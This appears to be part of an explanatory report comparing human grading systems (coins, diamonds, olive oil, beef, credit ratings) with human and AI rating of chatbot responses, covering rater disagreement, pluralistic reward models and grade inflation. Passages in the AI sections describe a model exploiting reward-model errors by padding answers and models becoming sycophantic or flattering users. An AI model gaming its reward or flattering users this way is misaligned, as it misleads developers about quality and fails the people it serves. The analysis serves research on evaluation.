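Suppose the answer with the false deadline gets scores of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 from five raters. The mean is 3.6, while the median and the most common score are both 4. The median is the better summary if the rater who gave the 1 clicked the wrong button, but it discards the only correct score if that rater was the only one who checked the deadline. No formula can distinguish these cases, so the developer should have someone read responses with an isolated low score before combining the scores.

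For preference labels, the choice is usually between a majority vote of ordinary raters and an expert's judgment. The table assumes that ordinary raters pick the better response 80% of the time, an expert does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Ordinary labels per pair | Expert needed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | never | 80% |
| Majority of three | 3 | never | 90% |
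| Two raters, and a third if they disagree | 2.3 | never | 90% |
| Two raters, and an expert if they disagree | 2 | 32% of pairs | 94% |

Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree gives exactly the same results as always using three, with about 23% fewer labels. GIA and PCGS also call in more graders when the first ones disagree.

PCGS then has another grader check the result. This helps catch slips, but a grader who already knows the proposed grade doesn't give an independent opinion. In the last row of the table, most of the remaining errors are pairs on which both ordinary raters made the same mistake. The expert never sees these pairs, and so should also review a random sample of pairs on which the raters agreed.

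On hard pairs, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. If only 40% of raters notice a subtle legal error in a response, a majority of three will choose correctly 35% of the time.

Adding graders from the same organisation doesn't correct for a standard they all share. According to an article in JCK, an American jewellery trade magazine, apparently from the mid-1990s, GIA at the time had six people grade each diamond and sometimes used 18 for a major stone, while other laboratories used at least three. JCK sent the same five diamonds to three laboratories, and only one stone got identical grades from all of them. Two stones differed by one grade and the other two by two grades. Five stones are too few to estimate an error rate, but one of the differences came from the laboratories' standards, so more graders would not have removed it. GIA marked a heart-shaped diamond down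 for a tiny chip, which the other laboratories deliberately overlooked because a cutter could easily polish it out.

### The olive oil panel's limit on disagreement

The International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) requires 8 to 12 trained tasters, who work in silence in separate booths. Each marks the strength of every defect, such as rancidity, and of three good qualities on a 10 cm line. The panel leader takes the median for each, and a formal rule determines when the tasters disagree too much for the result to be used. An oil is extra virgin if the median of its strongest defect is 0.0 and its median fruitiness is above 0. It is virgin if the median of its strongest defect is above 0.0 but no higher than 3.5. The Council's *Revising the method for the organoleptic assessment of virgin olive oil* (2026) changed only the guide to tasting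 rooms, so these rules still apply.

The leader also calculates a "robust coefficient of variation" for the strongest defect and for fruitiness:

error of the median = 1.25 × interquartile range / (1.35 × √number of tasters)

coefficient of variation = 100% × error of the median / median

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. If the coefficient is above 20.0%, the panel must taste the oil again in another session.

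In the Council's example, eight tasters give 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. The median is 1.75 and the interquartile range is 0.7, so the error is 0.23 and the coefficient is 13.1%, which is low enough for the result to stand.

The formula includes 1.25 because the panel uses a median, which limits the effect of one wild score. When scores follow a bell curve, a median's error is about 25% larger than a mean's. Eight tasters with a median are therefore about as precise as five with a mean.

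The rule works less well for the most valuable distinction, whether an oil is extra virgin. An extra virgin oil has a median defect of zero, and nothing can be expressed as a percentage of zero, so the limit can check only the oil's fruitiness. With eight tasters, the median is zero if at least five taste no defect, however bad the oil seems to the other three. If each taster has a 40% chance of noticing a faint defect, a panel will call the oil extra virgin about 59% of the time, and two panels will disagree on it nearly half the time.

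Real panels have similar trouble. Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain* describes a test by the consultancy Vilcon, which sent coded samples to 28 approved laboratories. Panels downgraded 7 of 33 oils that officials had certified as extra virgin. Almost half of the verdicts on oils near the boundary were downgrades, but panels agreed almost completely on clean, fruity oils. Oils that start in the top class can only move down, so the test can't establish Vilcon's conclusion that the errors always hurt producers. A fair estimate of the losses would also count virgin oils that panels wrongly promoted.

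For AI responses, a limit on how far apart scores can be is more useful than the formula. When scores exceed that limit, a developer can send the response to more raters instead of storing an average nobody agrees with. The median is a poor choice for safety, though, because five raters who saw nothing wrong would outvote three who found dangerous advice.

The Council tells tasters to ignore their personal tastes and report only what they perceive. Raters checking a fact should do the same. But raters who say which answer they prefer are reporting their tastes, and a second session won't bring those tastes closer together.

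### Why raters disagree

A developer needs to know why raters disagree before deciding what to do about it:

| Cause | What the developer sees | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A rater scores nearly everything lower but ranks responses as others do | Correct the scores |
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts their own earlier labels or fails check items | Add labels, retrain the rater or discard the work |
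| Unclear criterion | Raters are consistent with themselves but explain the criterion differently | Rewrite it and collect new labels |
| Different values | Raters are consistent, explain the criterion the same way and still disagree | Keep both answers |

Raters can also contradict themselves because they have no stable preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, and then more careful work won't help.

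Statistics alone can identify only some of these causes. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separated wine judges' bias, their ability to tell wines apart and their random variation. Their method shows which judges are strict or erratic, but a judge who understands "balance" differently and one who simply dislikes sweet wine could produce the same scores, so someone has to ask the judges for their reasons.

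In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then scored eight qualities of 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Overall reliability was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", or how clearly a response explains the limits of AI (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203). One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the strict one said a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one considered it enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

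A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, so a negative alpha doesn't have to mean that some raters scored low when others scored high. Jafari and colleagues read it that way, and call the dispute an irreducible conflict of values. But the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, and only slightly more often (96%) when the lenient one gave a 4.

The interviews are better evidence, and they suggest that the psychiatrists disagreed both because the criterion was unclear and because their values differ. The developer could split the question in two. The first question, "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?", has a factual answer on which the psychiatrists would nearly always agree. Their dispute is over the second, "Should it have said so?" Averaging a 2 and a 4 doesn't settle that dispute, and the resulting 3 would train a reward model on a standard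 that neither psychiatrist holds.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the short answer about the carpet and 40 prefer the letter. If the developer stores only the majority label, training keeps pushing the two scores apart. If the developer instead stores all 100 labels, or the 60% share, the scores settle 0.41 apart, the gap at which the reward model predicts the 60-40 split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares these approaches with a reward model that estimates both an average score and its spread.

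Obvious errors should be removed first. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes self-contradictory labels but keeps differences of degree, such as when one rater labels a pair of responses "good" and "normal" and another labels them "good" and "bad". This is a narrow definition of legitimate disagreement, because both raters still prefer the same response.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping raters' disagreement in the training data changes the resulting model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. They trained separate models on every rating, the majority rating, the average, one rater's score, or only the responses all raters agreed on. Training on every rating reduced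 toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority rating.

This is encouraging, but keeping every rating also leaves about three times as many training examples, which could explain some of the gain. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model represents more people's views.

Keeping the split in the reward model doesn't by itself help the minority. The short answer still scores higher, so a model trained to maximise the score will learn to give everyone the short answer, including the 40% who want the letter.

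### One standard or several

The direct solution is to train separate reward models for people who want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual method, which sorts raters into groups by demographics or patterns in their choices and fits a reward model to each group. Other methods estimate preferences for each person.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that any single score risks oversimplifying real differences, even if developers limit how strongly they optimize the model for it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that recruiting diverse raters isn't enough if developers reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

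Separate models help only if the developer knows which one a user needs. In the carpet example, a single model that always gives the short answer suits 60% of tenants. Two models suit 80% if the developer guesses each tenant's preference correctly 80% of the time, but are no better than one if it guesses correctly only 60% of the time.

Demographics may be a poor basis for such guesses. Ali and colleagues found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But people within each of the six groups they compared also disagreed a lot about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

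Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used answers to opinion surveys to adapt four small models to 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. With the method that worked best, every group's model moved closer to that group's opinions, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened in all five categories. The widening was clear for politics, gender and marital status but could be chance for education and income. Before training, the models matched Democrats' opinions better than Republicans', and Democrats also gained more from it. The models initially matched women's opinions less well than men's, but women gained about three times as much and overtook men.

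The gains were also limited. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the adapted models chose their own group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29%. Training also made some groups' models agree with users more readily on unrelated questions, and others less. For each of the 13 groups, Zhao and colleagues treated the most common answer as the correct one, so a group split 55 to 45 looked unanimous.

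The case for a single standard is strongest where some preferences are harmful. *Position* (2026) accepts the criticism that ordinary RLHF averages away contested judgements, but argues that developers should start from a fixed minimum standard, even though it would rule out a vast range of people's actual preferences. A tenant may prefer to hear that the landlord is always wrong, but a separate reward model for such tenants would only train the AI to flatter them. Deciding what belongs in the minimum is difficult because whoever writes it can present their own taste as a principle.

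Legal accuracy and protection from serious harm should be held to the same standard for everyone, with experts settling disputes. Length and tone can vary, and asking tenants what they want is often the most accurate way to find out, with no need to guess from demographics. The psychiatrists' dispute fits neither group. A model can't both remind a user that it is an AI and leave the reminder out, so the developer has to choose a rule. The developer should record that somebody made that choice, and why, rather than settle the question by averaging grades.

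## Why grades rise when quality does not

Grades can rise without any rise in quality in three ways: selection, pressure from customers who can take their business elsewhere, and drift, a gradual change in the standard graders apply. Selection happens when an owner gets several grades for the same item and keeps only the best. Averaging those grades would cancel out much of their random error, but keeping the best preserves errors in the owner's favour. A remedy for one of these causes often does nothing about the others.

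### Keeping the best of several grades

Suppose a grader's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s, and an owner submits the same coin twice. The higher grade equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is right in the long run, so all of the bias comes from the gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.798 times that:

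expected gain from two tries = ½ × 0.798 × √2 × s = 0.56s

For n tries, the best error is below a given value only if all n errors are, which leads to a general formula:

expected gain = s × ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one error, measured in units of s, is below x.

| Submissions | Best grade, on average | Typical error of the average grade |
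|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.00s |
| 2 | 0.56s too high | 0.71s |
| 5 | 1.16s too high | 0.45s |
| 10 | 1.54s too high | 0.32s |

Grades can rise even if no grader is lenient. Each resubmission adds less to the expected best grade than the one before, so eventually the gain isn't worth the fee.

Jin, Kato and List (2006), in *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets*, had three companies and three dealers grade the same 212 sports cards. The companies didn't know about the experiment. After each company returned a card in its sealed plastic case, the researchers removed the case and sent the card on. They estimated every grader's cutoffs and typical error on a common scale of quality. At PSA, the oldest company, a 9 started at 0.57 and a 10 at 0.97, and the typical error was 0.155.

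With those figures, a card in the middle of the 9s has a 10% chance of getting a 10 on one try and a 40% chance of getting at least one 10 in five tries. For a card three quarters of the way up, the chances are 26% and 77%. These odds assume that PSA's error is independent each time. Jin and colleagues never sent a card to the same company twice, so part of the 0.155 could be a consistent opinion of the card that resubmission wouldn't change.

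Sellers can also exploit differences between grading companies. Jin and colleagues describe a seller who sends a card to BGS first. If the grade is below 9.5, the seller cracks open the case and tries PSA, and if PSA gives less than a 10, the seller moves on to SGC. They write that this is common in the trade, though they had too little data to test it.

### What is known about coin "gradeflation"

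Coin collectors complain that the same coins get higher grades than they used to. Bowers (2016), in *How gradeflation encourages resubmissions*, says that resubmitting coins profits both sides, since the owner gets a more valuable grade and the grading company gets another fee. He recalls an investor who paid $100,000 in the 1980s for what was then the only Morgan silver dollar graded Proof 68. By 2016 the two leading companies had given that grade or higher more than 350 times.

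That comparison doesn't measure how much standards have loosened, because many owners had not yet submitted their coins in the 1980s. The companies' totals also count every grading, so a coin graded twice can be counted twice. A collector who posts online as tradedollarnut compared his silver dollars with the ten highest grades PCGS had recorded for each date (*Keeping up with the Jones's.....the effects of a decade of gradeflation*, 2017). The average of those top grades had risen by 0.62 points in about ten years.

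Other collectors replied that this could happen without leniency. If an owner cracks open a case and doesn't return the old label, PCGS counts the coin again. One said that the eight top grades listed for the 1866 dollar belonged to just three coins. Another imagined a date with five coins graded 63, two 64, two 65 and one 66. If the owner of a 64 resubmits it five times, gets a 64 every time and keeps the labels, the top ten becomes seven 64s, two 65s and one 66. The average rises from 63.9 to 64.4, although no coin has a higher grade than before. PCGS also introduced plus grades in 2010, and its rankings count each plus as half a point.

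Rick Snow, a dealer who specialises in Indian cents, believes that 50% to 75% of coins in sealed holders are overgraded by the standards of the 1990s. He has an interest in saying so, because he sells his own seal of approval for properly graded coins. A Numismatic News columnist writes in *Gradeflation hurts coin collectors* that no service now grades as conservatively as services did in the early 1980s. Bidders often compete harder for coins in early holders, according to Heritage Auctions' *Early coin holders command attention*. They may believe that old grades were stricter, but Heritage also mentions nostalgia and the look of the holders.

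Some coins have probably gained grades because companies became more generous, but neither the counts nor the dealers' accounts show how many. Snow makes a more convincing case that owners of accurately graded coins lose money once buyers expect grades to be inflated. In 2013 he sold an 1877 cent that he considered a true AU50 (light wear) for $4,500. Price guides later listed that grade at $2,600 to $2,850 because they relied on auction sales of more worn coins with the same label.

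### When the customer can go elsewhere

A grading company that depends on fees has a reason to be generous if a stricter grade sends the customer to a competitor. In JCK's *Labs Grade Diamonds, But Who Grades the Labs?*, the head of one laboratory says dealers regularly ask him to grade stones a certain way in return for their business. A jeweller in Minneapolis showed the magazine two reports on the same two-carat diamond. One graded it K in colour and VS1 in clarity, worth about $11,200. The other, from a lenient laboratory, graded it one step higher on both, worth about $14,000. The jeweller had started selling stones with lenient reports after losing customers to shops that already did.

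The best-known case involved laboratories that used the name EGL (European Gemological Laboratory). Rapaport's *Honest Grading* accuses one of them, EGL International, of commonly grading diamonds four or more steps higher in colour and clarity than GIA would. Some dealers bought GIA-graded stones only if EGL International would upgrade them by three to five steps. A one-carat diamond graded F by EGL International sold for $4,200, while one graded F by GIA sold for $7,300. The trade had evidently corrected for the generous grading, but a shopper who assumed the two grades were equivalent would have mistaken the cheaper diamond for a bargain.

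RapNet, Rapaport's online trading network, stopped listing any EGL reports on 1 October 2014. It accepted that reports could reasonably differ by one colour grade and one clarity grade, and that some EGL laboratories were closer to GIA's standard than others, but it banned reports from every EGL laboratory because of the confusion between them.

EGL USA, a separately owned company, replied that the delisting "penalizes us for our name", according to National Jeweler's *RapNet's EGL decision ignites flurry of reactions*. It had a good case, because it had already spent years in court trying to keep overseas EGL reports out of the United States, and its lawyer had argued in court that those laboratories overgraded, according to JCK. When JCK sent one diamond to four laboratories before the ban, EGL USA graded its color E and the other three graded it F, while all four gave it the same clarity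 grade. That difference was within RapNet's own tolerance, though one diamond isn't enough to show that a laboratory grades reliably.

The EGL network's new manager told JCK that a GIA G might be an EGL F because EGL's master stones had always differed slightly from GIA's and its graders also judged colour through the top of the stone. He didn't defend differences of five grades, and said EGL International would close. A different standard can be honest, but using GIA's letters for it was bound to mislead shoppers.

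RapNet later agreed to list reports from GHI, a new laboratory with the same owner as EGL USA, but insisted it would never list EGL USA again (National Jeweler's *Diamond grading reports from 2 labs added to RapNet*). It would have been fairer to regrade a sample of stones from each laboratory and ban the laboratories that failed than to ban a name.

### Does competition make graders lenient?

Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation* describes this process for bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The issuer asks each agency how much protection against losses it would require to rate the safest part of the bond AAA, then pays only the agencies it picks. Banks passed over Moody's after it demanded more protection for the riskiest of these bonds, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in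 Property Bonds* (2017). Choosing agencies this way would raise ratings even if none of them gave in to pressure, because the most favourable of three honest opinions is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

Research on whether competition between rating agencies worsens grade inflation is mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The worse predictions matter more, because safer borrowers could explain only the higher ratings. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and corporate bond ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries.

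For bonds built from pools of loans, *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, and that established agencies' ratings rose when issuers shopped around. For government bonds, S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS gained it (*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*). The evidence that competition inflates ratings seems strongest where an issuer can find out the likely rating before deciding which agency to pay.

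Competition had the opposite effect on sports cards. BGS, the last of the three companies to enter the market, had the smallest typical error (0.091) and the strictest standard at the top. It gave none of the 212 cards a 9.5 or a 10, while PSA gave eleven 10s. Price guides listed the companies' grades separately, and Jin and colleagues found that prices reflected the differences in strictness. A strict company can win customers if buyers pay more for cards with its grades.

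Diamond shoppers rarely have such a guide, and inexperienced buyers rely heavily on a grade. In 1997 Jin and colleagues auctioned the same baseball card with and without its PSA grade of 8. Non-dealers bid an average of $28 without the grade and $52 with it, while dealers bid $41 and $44. The groups were small, and for one of the four cards tested, the grade didn't raise non-dealers' bids. A reward model depends on grades much as inexperienced buyers do, because its training uses every label at face value unless the developer corrects for who gave it.

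### Drift

Standards can change without any pressure from customers. A grader who judges each item against recent ones will be more generous after a run of poor items, much as GIA's graders saw a colour chip as paler when it lay beside darker chips. This makes grades rise only if recent items have become worse. If items are improving, the same habit keeps grades level.

Grades can also drift steadily upwards if graders learn the standard from items that other people have already graded. Owners resubmit coins they think deserve a higher grade and keep the ones that were graded too high, so graded coins tend to have generous grades. A new grader who studies those coins to learn what a 65 looks like will pick up a looser standard, and the next round of selection starts from that standard. This plausibly explains part of the rise in coin grades, but nobody has established that it does.

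Such errors add up quickly because they all point the same way. In the earlier cotton example, random copying errors added up to half a grade after 25 years. If every error were instead a tenth of a grade too generous, the total would be two and a half grades.

### Regrading old items beside new ones

The best way to tell inflation from improvement is to mix old items with new ones, hide which are which, and have today's graders grade them all:

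change in standard = old items' grade today − old items' original grade

change in quality = new items' grade today − old items' grade today

Suppose AI responses averaged 3.6 out of 5 last year and average 4.1 this year. If raters now give last year's responses an average of 3.9, looser standards account for 0.3 of the increase and better quality for only 0.2.

The old items chosen for regrading must be a random sample. The 1970s diamonds that come back to GIA are not a random sample, because their owners decided which to send. Regrading last year's best-scoring responses would also mislead, because some scored well by luck and would score lower today even if the standard had not changed.

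If a single score is typically off by 0.7 points, two scores of the same response typically differ by about one point, and re-scoring 400 old responses is enough to measure a change in standard to within 0.1. Raters may recognise an older model's style, so the developer should ask some of them to guess each response's age. The sample should exclude responses with facts that have since changed.

### Is American beef really getting better?

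US beef grades have risen. Johnson (2026), of Oklahoma State University, reports that the share of carcasses graded Prime or Choice rose from less than 65% in 2010 to more than 84% in 2025, while Select fell from 30% to 13%. The rise then sped up. Drovers' *Prime Beef Production Surges as Select Grade Hits Record Lows* (2026) reports that Prime exceeded 17% in five of six weeks, compared with 13% in the same period a year earlier. Select fell from 12% to 8.2%, and Choice stayed just under 72%.

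Johnson attributes the rise in grades to ranchers breeding cattle with more marbling and feedlots keeping them longer. Angus Beef Bulletin (2026) reports that feeding cattle for 190 days or more was common in 2024 and 2025, and that the average feedlot stay was the longest on record. Buyers pay premiums for higher grades, which gives feedlots a good reason to keep cattle longer.

The other possibility is that graders, or the settings of the cameras now used in many plants, have become steadily more lenient. The 1978 audit and the later comparison with cameras suggest that graders have long been generous, but constant generosity doesn't make grades rise.

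Prime grew from 13% to 17% of carcasses, while the share below Choice fell from about 15.4% to 11.3%. If marbling follows a bell curve, these changes correspond to shifts of 0.17 and 0.19 standard deviations, so either the cattle changed or every boundary moved by about the same amount. Graders can't have loosened only the boundary for Prime, because then Choice would have shrunk and Select would have stayed the same.

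Carcass weight supports the first explanation because it doesn't depend on a grader's judgment of marbling. In the week ending 1 November 2026, carcasses averaged 975 pounds in lots where at least 95% graded Choice or better, and 955 pounds in lots where 85% to 90% did (USDA, 2026). The difference is small, and weight is only a rough guide to marbling.

The speed of the change is harder to explain. The share of Prime and Choice moved by about 0.6 standard deviations in the 15 years to 2025, an average of 0.04 a year. The latest annual shift was more than four times that. Breeding is too slow to cause such a jump, though longer feeding could. Neither can explain much of what happened in Nebraska in early March 2026, when plants averaged 24.3% Prime, up nearly 7% in one week. Oklahoma Farm Report's *Quality Soaring Higher* (2026) calls this "staggering enough to raise questions", though it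 adds that carcasses were 32 pounds heavier than a year before. The cause could be a different mix of cattle or a change in how plants graded them.

Most of the rise since 2010 is probably real, but only regrading could establish how much. The original carcasses are gone, but if plants have kept camera images of ribeyes from 2010 or 2017, USDA could mix them with current ones and ask graders to judge them all. Laboratory measurements of fat would be a second check. If beef that barely makes Choice today contains less fat than beef that barely made it in 2010, the standard has loosened.

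### The same three mechanisms in AI

Public leaderboards most closely resemble coin resubmission. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the one that scored best. In the paper's simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer submitted several variants while the stronger family's developer submitted one.

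Unlike a resubmitted coin, the variants really differ, so part of the gain is genuine. Let t be the spread in the variants' true quality, s the typical error of their scores, and c the multiplier from the earlier table:

winner's expected lead over the average variant = c × √(t² + s²)

genuine part of that lead = c × t² / √(t² + s²)

If a developer tests ten variants, and true quality and voting noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will on average appear to be 21.8 points better than the average variant but will really be only 10.9 points better. If the variants are all equally good, the winner will still appear to lead by 15.4 points, all of it from noise. The developer can remove the false part of the lead by collecting fresh votes on the winner after choosing it, but still won't know whether the winner merely suits the tastes of people who visit that site.

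The same arithmetic applies when a reward model is used to pick the best of 64 responses, for which c is about 2.3. If the reward model's errors are as large as the real differences between responses, only half of the winner's lead in score is real. Training can do more damage than picking, because it changes the model to produce responses that exploit the errors. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 points for each paragraph, but tenants with worn carpets gain nothing from paragraphs after the second. A model that learns to write ten paragraphs will score 2.4 points higher than one that writes two, without helping the tenants more. A developer can detect this by asking raters to compare responses from early and late in training, shown in random order. Quality hasn't improved if the score has climbed but raters prefer the late responses only half the time.

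Customer pressure inflates commercial grades, but it is less likely to inflate training labels. A diamond dealer profits from an inflated grade, whereas a developer who trains on inflated labels gets a worse model. The incentives are much closer to those in commercial grading when a developer pays for an evaluation and publishes the results, or when a team's bonus depends on its model's ratings. Labelling firms also want to keep their clients, but a firm that keeps the raters who agree most with a client's staff inflates agreement rather than scores.

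Ratings in a commercial product can rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 60 of 100 users give a thumbs up to 90% of responses and the other 40 give one to 40%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less satisfied group quits, the average rises to 77.5% with no change to the model. The developer should follow the same users over time and count those who leave.

Drift among raters may well push scores down instead of up. Raters who see better responses every month are likely to expect more, so scores can stay flat while the model improves. An LLM judge that the developer never changes can't get used to good responses this way, but replacing it with a newer version may suddenly change the standard. The developer should have the new judge rescore a sample of old responses before comparing its scores with the old judge's.

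### Which remedies work on what

| Remedy | Keeping the best grade | Customer pressure | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set | No effect | Helps if outsiders can check grades against it | Helps |
| Hiding where an item came from | No effect | Stops favours to particular customers | Helps only if old items are mixed in |
| One submission, or an average of all | Helps | No effect | No effect |
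| Graders whom the graded party neither chooses nor pays | No effect | Helps | No effect |

PCGS's experience shows the limits of a private reference set. In 1988 the company advertised a permanent set of example coins and promised that its standard would never change. Bowers thinks grades rose anyway. He raises the idea of reference coins that people can examine, like the government's reference weights. Outsiders could then check whether graders still follow the standard. AI developers could similarly publish some of their reference responses with the agreed grades.

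Hiding the customer's name from graders prevents individual favours, such as the special treatment that good customers are rumoured to get in coin grading, but it can't stop a company from loosening its standard for everyone. AI developers should hide from raters which model wrote each response and when, especially if the raters know which model the developer hopes will win.

Limiting each coin to one submission is hard to enforce, because an owner can crack open the case and submit the coin as if it had never been graded. Leaderboard operators can log every variant a developer tests and publish all the scores. When the same item is graded repeatedly, averaging the grades is better than banning resubmission, because it removes the bias and makes the grade more precise.

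The best evidence on paying graders differently comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than the measurements cost. In the comparison group, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

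For the other half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another agency repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

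A similar system for published AI evaluations would assign an approved evaluator to each model at random, pay a flat fee from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests. The repeats would work best for tests that have definite answers, as pollution readings do, because honest evaluators can disagree about helpfulness. Inside a company, the people who train a model should not choose or manage the raters who decide whether it has improved.

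## Whether the grade measures what matters

USDA's marbling grades are meant to predict how good the cooked meat will be, but graders never taste it. Even if two graders gave every carcass in a plant the same grade, their agreement wouldn't show that the predictions were right.

### How well marbling predicts a good steak

*Effect of Marbling Degree on Beef Palatability in Bos taurus and Bos indicus Cattle* (Wheeler, Cundiff and Koch, 1994) tested whether marbling predicts eating quality in 1,667 cattle raised on the same feed. The researchers measured the force needed to cut through cooked steaks, and eight trained tasters scored tenderness, juiciness and flavour. Marbling explained at most 5% of the variation in these qualities. In the larger group of breeds, 29% of carcasses with "small" marbling, the minimum for Choice, produced steaks tougher than the study's cutoff, compared with 42%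 of those with "slight" marbling, which fall into Select.

*Relationships between USDA camera-based quality grades and beef sensory attributes* reports much higher figures. Across 718 carcasses, marbling explained 40% of the variation in trained tasters' tenderness scores and 61% in their overall scores. According to Beef Research, an American industry site, an overall score of at least 7.5 out of 15 counted as a positive experience.

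| Marbling | Usual grade for young cattle | Steaks with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly or moderately abundant | Prime | 98–99% |
| Modest or moderate | Upper Choice | 80–90% |
| Small | Lower Choice | 62% |
| Slight | Select | 29% |
| Traces | Standard | 15% |

Most of the gap between 5% and 40% probably comes from how the researchers chose the cattle. The share of variation that marbling explains depends on how much the marbling itself varies:

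share explained = variance due to marbling / (variance due to marbling + variance due to everything else)

The 718 carcasses came from seven degrees of marbling, while 89% of the cattle in Wheeler and colleagues' older study had one of two neighbouring degrees. If the 718 were spread evenly across the seven degrees, their variance in marbling was about eight times that of the older study. Cutting that variance to an eighth would reduce the 40% to about 8%, even if marbling affected tenderness just as much.

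*Identifying Premium-Quality Beef in the United States* reports that 320 consumers in Texas generally preferred beef with more marbling, but often rated neighbouring degrees of marbling about the same. Marbling is therefore a good guide for choosing between Prime and Select, but a poor one for choosing between two steaks with similar marbling.

Tests of raters have the same weakness. Raters who can tell an excellent response from a terrible one may do little better than chance at choosing the better of two good ones, and those comparisons matter most for improving a strong model.

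### Grades built from taste tests

The Australian industry created Meat Standards Australia (MSA) after consumers complained that beef was inconsistent. Its designers started from the eating quality of cooked beef instead of the carcass, and they chose ordinary beef eaters to judge it rather than machines or trained tasters. *Consumer assessment of eating quality* (Watson, Gee and colleagues, 2008) explains this as a choice of validity over reliability. Training makes tasters' scores more alike, but it may also move their average away from what the public thinks. Untrained tasters disagree more, but the average of a representative sample is right, and adding tasters makes it more precise.

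Each person eats seven samples. The first is a steak of middling quality that gives everyone a similar starting point. The other six come in a balanced order, so that each product appears equally often in every position and before and after every other product. Ten people taste each cut. They score it from 0 to 100 on four qualities and also tick a category: unsatisfactory, good everyday, better than everyday or premium. The scores combine like this, according to McGilchrist and Sarker (2025), in *Comparison of USDA and MSA Graded Beef*:

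eating quality = 0.3 × tenderness + 0.1 × juiciness + 0.3 × flavour + 0.3 × overall liking

A steak that scores 70, 60, 65 and 66 gets a combined score of 66.3. MSA drops the two highest and two lowest of the ten results and averages the other six to limit the effect of unusual scores, according to Meat & Livestock Australia's *How MSA grades are determined*. It then sets the boundaries between grades by comparing the scores with the categories people ticked. Three stars start at 46 points, four at 64 and five at 77, so 66.3 earns four stars.

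Tasting every carcass is impractical, so MSA uses the taste tests to build a statistical model that predicts the score from things a plant can measure or record. These include marbling, carcass weight, acidity, signs of the animal's age and days of ageing. The model gives a separate prediction for each cut and cooking method, because a carcass with good steaks may have a poor roast. *Carcass assessment and value in the Australian beef and sheepmeat industry* (Stewart, Polkinghorne and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 140,000 Australians and about 60,000 people in 12 other countries have taken part in the tests.

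The predictions are good on average. They were within about two points of Korean and Australian consumers' actual scores for all but one muscle (*Beef quality grades as determined by Korean and Australian consumers*). In France they were within five points for most cuts, but off by up to 15 for a few (Legrand, *Prediction of beef eating quality in France*).

Predicting one person's verdict on one steak is harder. In a study of European consumers, Bonny used people's four scores to predict which category they would tick, and was right 68% of the time. This suggests that even someone who knew exactly how a diner would score a steak would often misjudge whether the diner would call it "good everyday" or "better than everyday". The 68% is not the accuracy of MSA's carcass model, which has to predict the scores too.

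McGilchrist and Sarker compared the two countries' grades by serving 144 cuts to 240 people in Tokyo. Five-star beef scored higher than Prime, Prime matched four stars, Choice matched three stars, and Select came last. The result favours MSA, but the organisation that published the report also promotes Australian beef, and the meat came from two American and three Australian plants. The USDA grades also matched the order of the tasters' scores. MSA's clearer advantage is that it grades each cut separately, which matters because the researchers found large differences between cuts with the same USDA grade.

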